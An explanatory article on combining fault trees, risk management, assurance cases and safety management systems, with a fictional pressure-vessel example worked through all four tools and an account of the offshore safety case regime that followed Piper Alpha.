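# Combining assurance cases, fault trees, risk management and safety management systems in one safety programme

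## The four tools and the question each one answers

Organisations that run nuclear plants, airlines, railways, oil platforms and weapons use four tools for much of their safety engineering, the work of keeping dangerous technology from harming people. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Risk management is the repeated process of finding hazards, judging the risks they create, reducing those risks and monitoring the results. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when it argues that the system is acceptably safe. A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's standing arrangements for safety, including who is responsible for what, who does the monitoring, who gets trained and what happens after an incident.

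The tools come from different industries, and different specialists tend to maintain them. In a combined programme, an organisation links two or more tools so that the people who use one also check or use what another has produced. The possible benefit of a link depends on what each tool misses on its own.

### Hazard, risk, residual risk and ALARP

A hazard is a potential source of harm: a tank of fuel, a worn brake, software that can send the wrong command. ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016) has a narrower version for aviation, a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft incident or accident. (ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, is the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards.)

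Risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A fuel tank is the same hazard in a desert and beside a school, but the risk is greater beside the school. Multiplying probability by severity gives the same average for one death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years, but most people would not treat these alike. A limit on risk can therefore specify both probability and severity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit for an AI system, under which the risk is unacceptable if the probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year.

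Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has taken all its measures. It is never zero, and someone has to accept it or refuse it. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) say that this person should weigh both the residual risks the organisation knows about and the risk that its understanding of them is wrong.

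How far to reduce a risk is a separate question. In British law the test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which engineers abbreviate to ALARP. The duty holder, the person or organisation legally responsible for the risk, must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a miner who died when a roadway collapsed. Suppose a guard on a machine costs £20,000 a year and prevents harm worth £10,000 a year. The guard would fail an ordinary cost–benefit test, but under ALARP the duty holder would probably have to fit it, because twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly more. If the guard cost £1 million a year, the duty holder could decline to fit it.

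Calling a risk ALARP means claiming that no reasonable measure remains to reduce it further. A calculation can estimate what a given measure would gain, but it can't establish that claim on its own, so somebody has to argue for it.

### Fault trees: how could this happen, and how often?

Boeing credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with conceiving the fault tree in 1962. Boeing then applied it to the Minuteman intercontinental missile, where one of the events to prevent was an inadvertent launch. The method later spread to nuclear power, aerospace, chemical processing and pharmaceuticals, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. A review group told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it could and should use the method more widely. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) presents the commission's own training course for general use.

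The analyst starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and asks what could immediately cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and stops at component failures for which data exist. A gate joins each event to its causes. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough. Under an AND gate all of them must occur. For two causes $A$ and $B$:

$$P(A \text{ AND } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

$$P(A \text{ OR } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ AND } B)$$

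Here $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ has happened. If the two causes are independent, it equals $P(B)$, so the AND gate's output has probability $P(A)P(B)$ and the OR gate's has probability $1-(1-P(A))(1-P(B))$. When the probabilities are small, analysts often add them at an OR gate.

One small tree in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) has the structure $D = A$ AND ($B$ OR $C$). If the basic failures $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent and have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, then $B$ OR $C$ has probability $1 - 0.98 \times 0.97 = 0.0494$, and the top event $D$ has probability 0.000494. The analyst can also rewrite the tree as ($A$ AND $B$) OR ($A$ AND $C$), where the two brackets are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. Adding their probabilities gives 0.0005, which is close enough to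 the exact value. The list of cut sets is often more useful than the probability, because any cut set with only one member is a single point of failure.

To work out how often an accident will happen, an analyst must also multiply the frequency of the event that starts it by the probability that each safeguard fails. If a pressure surge hits a vessel four times a year, and the relief valve fails to open once in a thousand demands, the vessel suffers an unrelieved surge 0.004 times a year, or once in 250 years. The calculation can include only one frequency, because multiplying two frequencies gives a meaningless figure.

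The product at an AND gate is where a fault tree can mislead most badly. Take two backup pumps, each with a 0.01 probability of failing when needed. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. Now let a fraction $\beta$ of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or the same botched repair. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the probability of losing both pumps becomes roughly

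$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ that is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent pumps, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. NASA's handbook has one section on modelling common causes and another on human error, and the tree includes either only if the analyst adds it.

A fault tree cannot reveal problems in anything the analyst left out of it. Vesely and colleagues warn that a decision based on a grossly wrong model of the system will also be grossly wrong. In their telephone example, an analyst investigating a quiet bell can consider only the instrument on the desk, but one investigating static on the line must include the wires outside. They concede that the boundary also depends on money and staff, and that an analyst short of resources must narrow it and expect to learn less. A design change produces a new system that needs its own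 analysis, but the technique includes no means of ensuring that somebody notices the change.

### Risk management: which risks matter, and what shall we do?

A fault tree covers one event. An organisation with several hundred hazards needs a way to decide which of them deserve a tree at all. The usual general description of that process is ISO 31000, a guideline that the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2009 and revised in 2018. It applies to any kind of risk, money included, and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which takes in good surprises as well as bad ones. Safety engineers can borrow the cycle and keep their own definition. The cycle runs like this:

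1. Set the scope, the context and the criteria. The organisation decides which system it is looking at and, before it has any results, what level of risk it would refuse.
2. Identify the risks: what could go wrong, from which hazards, and who could get hurt.
3. Analyse them. This means estimating likelihood and consequences with the existing controls in place, and it is where fault trees belong.
4. Evaluate them, by comparing the estimates with the criteria from step 1.
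5. Treat the ones that fail the comparison, then go round again, because a treatment may not work and may bring in a hazard of its own.

Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout. In ISO 31000, "risk assessment" covers steps 2 to 4. ICAO lists acceptance, mitigation, avoidance and transfer as the four options for treatment. Transfer warrants some caution in safety work, because insurance shifts the cost of an injury without preventing it.

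The lasting product is the hazard log, a live record of every known hazard, its controls, its status and the person responsible for it. ICAO's Safety Management Manual describes a very similar register, which lets staff track each hazard, its assessment and the actions that followed. The manual also recommends using the register later for trend analysis, training, and audits of whether the controls exist and work.

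However, a system's total risk can be unacceptable even when every hazard in its log is acceptable. Forty hazards that each cause a fatal accident once in 100,000 years together cause one every 2,500 years, and no single row in the log shows that figure. A log can also miss hazards that no team checks for. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that two teams examine separately. The penetration testers (who attack software to find its weak points) check for familiar software vulnerabilities, and the safety board checks that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither team asks whether a doctored image in front of the camera could make the robot swerve into someone, and the robot passes both reviews.

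### Assurance cases: why should anyone believe it is safe enough?

The United Kingdom formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Other industries followed. Until then, assurance in sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not lead developers to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as the alternative that emerged. The reader of a safety case is to assume that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

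An assurance case has four parts. The claim is the statement the reader should come to believe. The evidence is the test results, analyses and operating records. The context is the conditions under which the claim holds. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and people tend to leave it out.

The relief valve from the fault tree shows why the argument matters. The claim is that the valve fails no more than once in a thousand demands, and the evidence is 500 tests without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, those tests show only that the failure probability is below about 0.6 per cent, which is six times the claimed limit. It would take about 3,000 tests without a failure to support the claim. Even then, someone would have to explain why results from a test bench apply to valves that have sat in salt air for five years. An engineer who has to write down the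 argument is more likely to notice both problems than one who copies 0.001 from a reliability handbook into the fault tree.

Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram below it holds a strategy for breaking the goal into smaller goals. A common strategy is "argue over each hazard in the hazard log". The branches end in circles, called solutions, which point to evidence. Rounded boxes at the side give context, and ovals give assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has not yet supported it. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and those with hollow heads mean "in the context of".

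A GSN diagram splits a claim into reasons for believing it, so its visual resemblance to a fault tree, which splits a failure into its causes, is misleading. Fault tree gates have formulas, but there is no standard way to calculate how much confidence in GSN's top goal the lower goals justify.

The notation also does not prevent bad arguments. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for AI systems in which the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A larger worry is that the people who write a safety case usually want permission to operate and know from the start what the conclusion has to be. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm and rubber-stamp. They recommend that the case reflect a risk management process that the developer has actually carried out, from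 early development onwards. Buhl and colleagues cite other critics who think the problem is more fundamental, because an adequate case is so hard to write and review that readers get false assurance.

### Safety management systems: who keeps it true, day by day?

The safety management system (SMS) is there to deal with drift, in which a plant becomes less safe without anyone deciding to make it so. For example, the assurance case may be sound on the day the regulator reads it, but then the maintenance contractor changes, two experienced supervisors retire, and the plant starts running at a higher pressure.

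Aviation has the most settled version. Conferences in 2006 and 2010 called for a single standard on safety management, and ICAO adopted Annex 19 in 2013, mostly by gathering up provisions that already stood in other annexes. States must require an SMS of airlines, maintenance firms, aircraft designers and manufacturers, air traffic services, certified aerodromes and some flying schools. The framework has four components, which divide into twelve elements:

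- **Safety policy and objectives.** The organisation names an accountable executive, who may delegate tasks but not accountability. It appoints a safety manager, keeps an SMS manual and coordinates its emergency plans. It also defines which levels of management may decide that a risk is tolerable, so that residual risk has an owner.
- **Safety risk management.** Staff identify hazards, both from things that have gone wrong and by looking ahead, and then assess and control the risks.
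- **Safety assurance.** The organisation measures its safety performance, checks that its risk controls work, looks for changes that could affect risk, and improves the SMS itself.
- **Safety promotion.** It trains people for their safety duties and tells them what they need to know, including why a procedure has changed.

Small operators may scale these elements down, but ICAO expects every provider to have all of them. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) revises the framework with effect from 26 November 2026. The new text adds "resources" to the title of the policy component and extends hazard identification to interfaces within and between organisations, which is roughly where the hazard in the robot example lay.

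An SMS includes risk management as one of its components, so the four tools overlap. It does not show whether any particular machine is safe. An auditor can confirm that a manufacturer holds its meetings, trains its staff and closes its incident reports on time, and still learn very little about whether the valve on one aircraft type will open. Safety indicators have the same weakness. In the 2016 edition, ICAO defined safety performance as safety achievement "as defined by its safety performance targets and safety performance indicators". An organisation that counts minor injuries will get better at preventing them, but it may learn nothing about a catastrophe that has not yet happened, because there is no data on it.

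### Terms that are easy to confuse

**Safety case and SMS.** A safety case covers a system, while an SMS covers an organisation. An airline has one SMS but may fly six types of aircraft. Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction for AI companies between a safety case for one model and a safety framework, the company-wide policy for managing risks from all its models. They argue that a safety case must show that the company followed its policy and explain why following it keeps the model's risk acceptable. The two overlap in practice because some regulators, such as offshore ones, want the safety case to describe the SMS.

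**Risk assessment and safety case.** A risk assessment produces a finding, such as "one unrelieved surge in 250 years", which a safety case uses to justify a decision. The safety case must explain why that frequency is low enough, why the model behind it can be trusted, and under what conditions the figure stops applying. A collection of risk assessments without these explanations is not a safety case.

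**Safety assurance and assurance case.** In an SMS, safety assurance is the activity of measuring, checking and managing change during operations. Kapusta and colleagues use "assurance" to mean the grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk, and an assurance case sets out those grounds. Two departments can therefore both report that they "do assurance" and mean quite different work. If somebody connects the activity to the assurance case, it can help keep the case accurate. One way to connect them is through safety performance indicators in the strict sense used by UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles. Such an indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds in operation. ICAO uses the term more loosely, and its indicators don't require a safety case.

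### Three ways of joining the tools

The safety case includes the risk calculations, summarises the hazard log and describes the SMS, so a reviewer has everything in one place and can check whether the parts agree. But this makes the safety case bulky, and few people may read a document of many volumes once it is approved.

**One process feeds the others.** Each tool keeps its own owner and format, and the organisation specifies what passes between them. The hazard log lists the hazards that the assurance argument must cover, the fault trees supply evidence, and monitoring under the SMS sends corrections back to both. Kapusta and colleagues propose a version of this in which a military programme reuses its existing safety, cybersecurity and ethics documents as evidence in one assurance case, to avoid repeating tests. They divide the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining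 it. The arrangement depends on the handovers, so if monitoring finds that the relief valve sticks once in 200 demands, the result is of little use until someone updates the fault tree and reopens the claim that relied on the old figure.

**A regulator requires the tools side by side.** Aviation largely works this way. A manufacturer needs approval for the aircraft, which involves technical safety analysis, and separately needs an SMS that its national authority finds acceptable. The amended Annex 19 notes that compliance with the rules for obtaining a certificate provides the foundation for an SMS, but this does not oblige anyone to compare the two sets of documents. This arrangement is the easiest to legislate because each requirement can have its own inspector. However, it links the tools only weakly, and it counts as a combined programme only if the organisation or the regulator makes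 the comparison anyway.

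## A worked example: one hazard carried through all four tools

The plant and figures in this example are fictional. A steel vessel holds flammable gas under pressure, and if the pressure rises too far, the vessel ruptures, probably killing anyone nearby. Before doing any calculations, the company sets the maximum tolerable rupture frequency at 2 in 100,000 per year, or $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The hazard log lists the pressurised gas as hazard H-12, with rupture as the event to prevent.

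About once every ten years, someone closes the wrong valve downstream and the pressure rises to a dangerous level. The vessel has two safeguards. An automatic shutdown senses the pressure and closes the inlet, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents the gas to a flare. Either one can protect the vessel on its own. Each fails on 1 per cent of demands (occasions when it has to work).

### The fault tree gives a pass

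The top event is rupture. Below it is an AND gate with three inputs: the overpressure, a failure of the shutdown and a failure of the relief valve. If the safeguards fail independently, the analyst can multiply:

$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per year}$$

That is half the limit, so the vessel passes.

Engineers make this calculation for real vessels. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020), an industry guideline, sets out the same multiplication and states that it assumes independence. With yearly tests, the guideline's figures give a failure probability of about 0.5 per cent for a relief valve and 1.7 per cent for a simple shutdown with one sensor, logic unit, solenoid and valve. Its example limit is stricter, below $1 \times 10^{-5}$ a year, and the fictional vessel would narrowly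 fail to meet it.

The 1 per cent depends on testing. A relief valve does nothing for years at a time, so if it seizes, nobody finds out until the next test or the next overpressure. Suppose each safeguard develops a hidden failure at a rate $\lambda$ of 0.02 a year, or once in fifty years, and the crew tests it at an interval $\tau$ of one year. Just after a test, the probability that the safeguard is out of action is zero. Just before the next test it is about $\lambda\tau$, or 2 per cent. Engineers call the average over the interval the probability of failure on demand:

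$$p \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2} = \frac{0.02 \times 1}{2} = 0.01$$

Multiplying two of these averages is a simplification, and it can make the vessel look safer than it is. If the crew tests both safeguards on the same day, both are at their least reliable in the same weeks. The average of the product is then

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau (\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{(\lambda\tau)^2}{3},$$

while the product of the averages is only $(\lambda\tau)^2/4$. The better figure is a third higher, which matches the correction factor of 1.33 that the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives for two systems. It raises the result to $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, still a pass. The steps below keep the simple multiplication and bring in the correction only where it matters.

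### The assurance case turns independence into a claim

The fault tree calculation multiplied the safeguards' failure probabilities, which assumes that they fail independently. The engineer who writes the assurance case has to state that assumption explicitly. Her main claim is that the vessel will rupture no more than $2 \times 10^{-5}$ times a year. She supports it with claims about how often overpressure occurs and how often each safeguard fails, and a claim that the safeguards fail independently. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) contains a small argument with the same structure about the software in a heating system, with separate claims for the control function, the monitor, and their independence.

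She has operating and test records as evidence for the frequencies, and a drawing that shows separate sensors and power supplies as evidence for independence. A reviewer asks who looks after the equipment and learns that one crew maintains both safeguards and sets them against the same pressure gauge. If the gauge reads low, the crew will set both to act too late.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) would call the faulty gauge a root cause and the shared crew a coupling factor, a common feature that lets one cause affect several components. Their *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* describes a real plant where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. All the valves drew on one hydraulic unit. Workers had recently overhauled it and probably left air in the lines.

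To put a number on the shared crew, the analyst turns to the beta-factor model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits it to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The calculation for the two backup pumps in the previous section used this model, so the probability of losing both safeguards is again $\beta p + ((1-\beta)p)^2$, where $\beta$ is the shared fraction of failures. The analyst puts $\beta$ at 5 per cent:

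$$0.05 \times 0.01 + (0.95 \times 0.01)^2 = 0.00050 + 0.00009 = 0.00059$$

$$0.1 \times 0.00059 = 5.9 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per year}$$

The vessel now fails, at nearly three times the limit. About 85 per cent of the new figure comes from the shared failures.

The 5 per cent is a judgement, and the assurance case should present it as one. The checklist in IEC 61508 produces values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian installations and suggested 11 per cent for relief valves and 12 per cent for shutdown valves. The industry's data handbook had given 5 per cent for both. However, they were counting valves of the same kind that failed together. A relief valve and a shutdown system have less in common than two relief valves do, and the beta-factor model fits such a mixed pair only roughly.

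### Risk management compares the remedies

The analyst enters the failed result in the hazard log under H-12, and the risk manager compares ways of getting below the limit.

| Option | Change in the calculation | Ruptures per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | $5.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | Fails |
| Add a second relief valve, same crew | Three safeguards instead of two | $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | Fails |
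| Halve the number of overpressures | 0.05 a year instead of 0.1 | $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | Fails |
| Test both safeguards every six months | $p$ falls to 0.005 | $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | Fails |
| Separate the crews and their gauges | $\beta$ falls to 0.005 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Passes |

A second relief valve would help very little, because the same crew would set all three devices against the same gauge and the shared failures would remain. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association describes a refinement of the model that halves the contribution from shared failures when any one of three devices is enough. Even with that refinement, the result would be $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is still too high.

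The company gives the relief valve to a different crew with its own gauge, and the analyst estimates that 0.5 per cent of failures remain shared:

$$0.1 \times \left[0.005 \times 0.01 + (0.995 \times 0.01)^2\right] = 1.5 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per year}$$

This passes narrowly. The result would fail again if $\beta$ rose above about 1 per cent, and separate crews do not prevent shared failures unrelated to maintenance. When Hauge and colleagues weighted the causes of common failures in relief valves, largely by judgement, they gave only 25 per cent to operation, maintenance and modification. The rest went to design, location, and causes such as sand, ice and corrosion. If separating the crews removed only a quarter of the shared failures here, $\beta$ would be 3.75 per cent and the result would be $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which clearly fails.

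So the 0.5 per cent becomes a claim too, and someone has to show that the same ice or dirt could not block both safeguards. In the fictional plant, the safeguards have different designs and separate pipe connections, and the reviewer accepts the figure, though a reviewer at a real plant should require stronger evidence.

If the crews test both safeguards on the same day, the result after the testing correction is $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$, only just below the limit. Moving one of the tests by six months lowers it to $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, because the two safeguards are then never at their least reliable at the same time. This costs almost nothing, so under ALARP the company would probably have to do it even though the vessel already meets the limit. A senior manager then accepts the residual risk in writing.

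### The SMS looks after the assumptions

The result now depends on how people will work while the vessel is in use. The company's safety management system assigns every assumption an owner and a threshold.

| Assumption behind H-12 | Owner | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Overpressure occurs 0.1 times a year | Operations manager | Three overpressures in five years |
| Each safeguard develops a hidden failure 0.02 times a year | Reliability engineer | Three failed tests in ten years across both safeguards, where 0.4 would be normal |
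| The crews test each safeguard every year | Engineering manager | A test more than a month late |
| The safeguards share no crew or gauge | Engineering manager | A new roster, contractor or test kit that ends the separation |

A few years later a planner who has never seen the fault tree proposes to save money by testing every two years. With $\tau = 2$, each safeguard's probability of failure on demand doubles to 0.02. If $\beta$ stays the same, the result is

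$$0.1 \times \left[0.005 \times 0.02 + (0.995 \times 0.02)^2\right] = 5.0 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per year}$$

Doubling the interval more than triples the frequency, because the independent part grows with the square of $p$. The vessel crosses the limit at an interval of about fourteen months. Nobody at the plant would notice the difference, because the most likely outcome over the next twenty years is no rupture with either interval.

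This mistake happens in real plants. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, report that assumptions in safety analysis reports, such as the length of test intervals, sometimes conflict with what the company has entered in its maintenance system. They want designers to hand over every such assumption to the people responsible for it in operation, including demand rates, repair times and the list of functions that nobody may bypass.

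The quality of the tests matters as well as their frequency. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90 per cent of hidden failures, and the other 10 per cent wait for an overhaul every ten years. By a formula in the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's guideline, the probability of failure on demand is then

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.02 \times 1}{2} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.02 \times 10}{2} = 0.019,$$

which is almost as bad as testing every two years. A schedule full of punctual tests would not reveal this.

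The operations manager, meanwhile, counts overpressures. At 0.1 a year, the plant should have 0.5 of them in five years, on average. It has three. If overpressures arrive at random, following a Poisson distribution, the probability of three or more is

$$1 - e^{-0.5}\left(1 + 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.014$$

If the estimate of 0.1 overpressures a year is right, the plant had only a 1.4 per cent chance of a run this bad. The estimate may therefore be wrong, and the assurance case has to be reopened. If the true rate is the observed 0.6 a year, the rupture frequency is $8.9 \times 10^{-5}$ a year, more than four times the limit. Even one overpressure every seven years would put it above the limit.

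This indicator is insensitive, though. If the true rate tripled to 0.3 a year, which is enough to fail the vessel, the plant would have only a 19 per cent chance of seeing three or more overpressures in five years. Lowering the threshold to two would raise the chance of catching the change to 44 per cent, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm from 1.4 to 9 per cent. The company would do well to investigate every overpressure rather than wait for the count to reach the threshold.

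### Taking the tools away one at a time

Without the fault tree, the reviewer could still have found the shared crew, but nobody could have said how much it mattered. The company might have bought the second relief valve and believed the problem was solved.

Without the assurance case, the first result, $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$, would probably have gone uncorrected. A careful analyst can include common causes in a fault tree without an assurance case, but one who forgets a common cause may not notice that it is missing. Here the assurance case stated the assumption in a sentence, and someone other than the analyst read it and asked for evidence.

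The company's limit came from risk management. If nobody had set it in advance, a manager could have worked out that $5.9 \times 10^{-5}$ means one rupture in 17,000 years and called that safe enough. Nobody would then have had to compare remedies or ask whether the same crew maintained both safeguards on other vessels in the hazard log.

Without an SMS, the documents would have been correct when the manager signed them, but the test interval would then have lengthened and the three overpressures would have been recorded in three separate shift reports. The file would still show $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for a vessel whose actual figure was $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ or worse.

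### The links that did the work

A plant could own all four tools and still make every one of these mistakes, if the people who kept them never compared notes. Four fairly dull arrangements prevented that here:

- The fault tree, the claims, the hazard log and the test schedule all use the identifier H-12, so a planner who wants to change the schedule can find the calculation that depends on it.
- Each assumption has a named owner, who has to know that the calculation relies on it.
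- Each assumption has a threshold, and wherever possible the analyst works it out from the calculation. The one-month allowance for late tests is reasonable because the vessel fails at fourteen months.
- When anything crosses a threshold, the owner must reopen the case. The analyst recalculates, the reviewer looks at the affected claims, and the manager accepts or refuses the residual risk again.

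IEC 61508 has a similar but narrower rule. Hauge and Lundteigen explain that when the hardware or software of a safety system changes, engineers must return to the relevant design phase, sometimes as far back as the hazard analysis. The fictional company's rule also covers changes in how people work and in how often the safeguards have to act.

Published methods build some of these links into diagrams and software, often starting from a bow-tie diagram. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes a bow-tie as a fault tree on the left, the hazardous event in the middle and an event tree of possible consequences on the right. A barrier works like an AND gate, because a failure gets past it only if the barrier fails too. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) points out that the diagram contains no numbers by default, but analysts can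 add them. In *ReSonAte* (2021), a method for autonomous systems, each barrier's probability of working depends on the current state of the system and its surroundings.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect the bow-tie to the safety argument by reading the diagram from right to left. In the resulting argument, the risk of each consequence is acceptable because its causes are under control, and the causes are under control because the barriers work and the initiating events are as rare as the analyst assumed. Each of these claims can have an indicator with a threshold. Applying this method to H-12 would automatically produce most of the engineer's argument. But an author should add a separate claim that the barriers fail independently, because that claim mattered most for the vessel and their outline doesn't include it.

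Their own example, also illustrative, is an aircraft that steers along the runway by camera. One barrier disengages the vision system when that system goes wrong. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75 per cent. They set the threshold at two failures in ten taxi operations. They then suppose the operator relaxes the barrier to get aircraft off the runway sooner, and it fails in four of ten operations. Combining the tests with the new data gives a success rate of $(24+6)/(32+10)$, or 71 per cent. Once they also update how often the runway markings are obscured, the estimated probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$.

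That is an increase of 49 per cent, but the risk stays in the same category on a standard risk matrix, so a company that watched only the category would miss the change. When the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the estimate reaches $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$, fifteen times the original, and there may still have been no accident to warn anyone.

The prototype software carries forward only the average of each estimate and drops the uncertainty, which is considerable after ten taxi operations. Denney and Pai also say that a company would have to adapt the method to its existing SMS and think carefully about who does the monitoring.

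## Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha: a safety case that contains the other tools

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire killed 167 men and destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform that Occidental operated in the British sector of the North Sea. Afterwards, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. That safety case had to include the risk assessment and a description of the safety management system. Australia has a similar regime.

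### The accident and the inquiry

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas. During the day, maintenance workers took the relief valve off one pump and fitted a metal plate over the open pipe. They had not put the valve back when their shift ended. That evening the other pump stopped and would not restart, so the night crew turned to the first one. Condensate most likely escaped around the plate and ignited.

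A permit-to-work system is supposed to prevent this. A permit is a form that authorises a job on dangerous equipment, and nobody should start the equipment while the permit is open. The night crew seem not to have known about the permit for the relief valve. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, said that the permit system was inadequate and that the platform had no clear procedure for handing over between shifts, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*. His inquiry had to infer much of the sequence of events. It sat for 180 days, but little physical evidence remained and no senior member of the platform's management had survived, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin.

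Most of the men who died had survived the first explosion. Within an hour and a half, the fire ruptured several gas risers, the pipes that bring gas up from pipelines on the seabed. Cullen recalled in The Chemical Engineer's *Lord Cullen Piper Alpha investigator* that there were no valves on the seabed to isolate the risers. The pipelines therefore kept feeding the fire. Summarising the inquiry's report in the House of Commons in November 1990, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, said that fewer men might have died in the accommodation block if someone had told them to get out by any means they could (Hansard, 1990).

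Cullen had expected his inquiry to be about hardware, but he found that safety management was involved in every part of it. Wakeham reported Cullen's conclusion that Occidental's senior managers were too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. They had already had a warning in 1987, when a worker died on Piper Alpha after the permit system broke down and a court fined Occidental for it.

Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, a few weeks before the explosion. Cullen called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). He partly blamed understaffing and poor guidance, but also doubted that this type of inspection could ever assess how an operator managed safety. An inspector who spends a day or two checking a sample of valves and ladders can't tell whether the night shift reads the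 permits.

### What the operator must submit

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that the operator should assess its own installation and present the results to the regulator as a safety case covering three subjects: the adequacy of the SMS, the control of major hazards, and the provision of a temporary refuge and a means of escape. He also wanted the operator to audit its SMS regularly and the regulator to review those audits. The regulator would then check how well the company audited itself, as well as inspecting equipment.

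The government accepted the recommendations and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Parliament's 1992 regulations made it illegal to operate an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case, after a transitional period that ended on 30 November 1995.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains how HSE decided whether to accept a safety case. Assessors first discussed their concerns informally. If that failed, they sent an "issue note" with a severity level. Level 1 meant the operator had to resolve the issue before HSE could accept the case, and level 2 meant the issue might prevent acceptance. HSE then used what it had learned to plan its inspections of each installation. Inspectors often checked whether the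 company's internal audits of its SMS worked and whether it analysed the hazards of design changes.

Australia's regulator is the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). NOPSEMA's *Safety case content and level of detail* (2022) names three main parts:

- The facility description covers the installation and its equipment.
- The formal safety assessment covers major accident events only. The operator must identify the hazards that could cause one, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each event, and identify the controls needed to bring the risk down to ALARP, according to the checklist from NOPSEMA (2021).
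- The SMS description explains how the company will keep those controls working.

A reviewer can check the parts of the safety case against each other. If the assessment relies on a fire pump, the facility description should show where the pump is, and the SMS description should include a procedure for testing it. Without that procedure, the calculation depends on tests that nobody has arranged. At Piper Alpha the fire pumps were on manual control when the explosion happened, so a calculation that assumed automatic starting would have been wrong that night.

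Britain replaced its regulations in 2005 and again in 2015. The 2015 version, which implemented a European Union directive, is still mainly meant to protect workers from major accidents but also covers pollution of the sea and coast, as Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* explains. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* also require a company to have a company-wide policy for preventing major accidents, which must address its officers' responsibility for ensuring that the policy works as intended. This is an attempt to reach the kind of senior manager Cullen had found too easily satisfied. The United States instead required offshore operators to have an SMS but not to submit a safety case.

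### One valve, from the calculation to the test sheet

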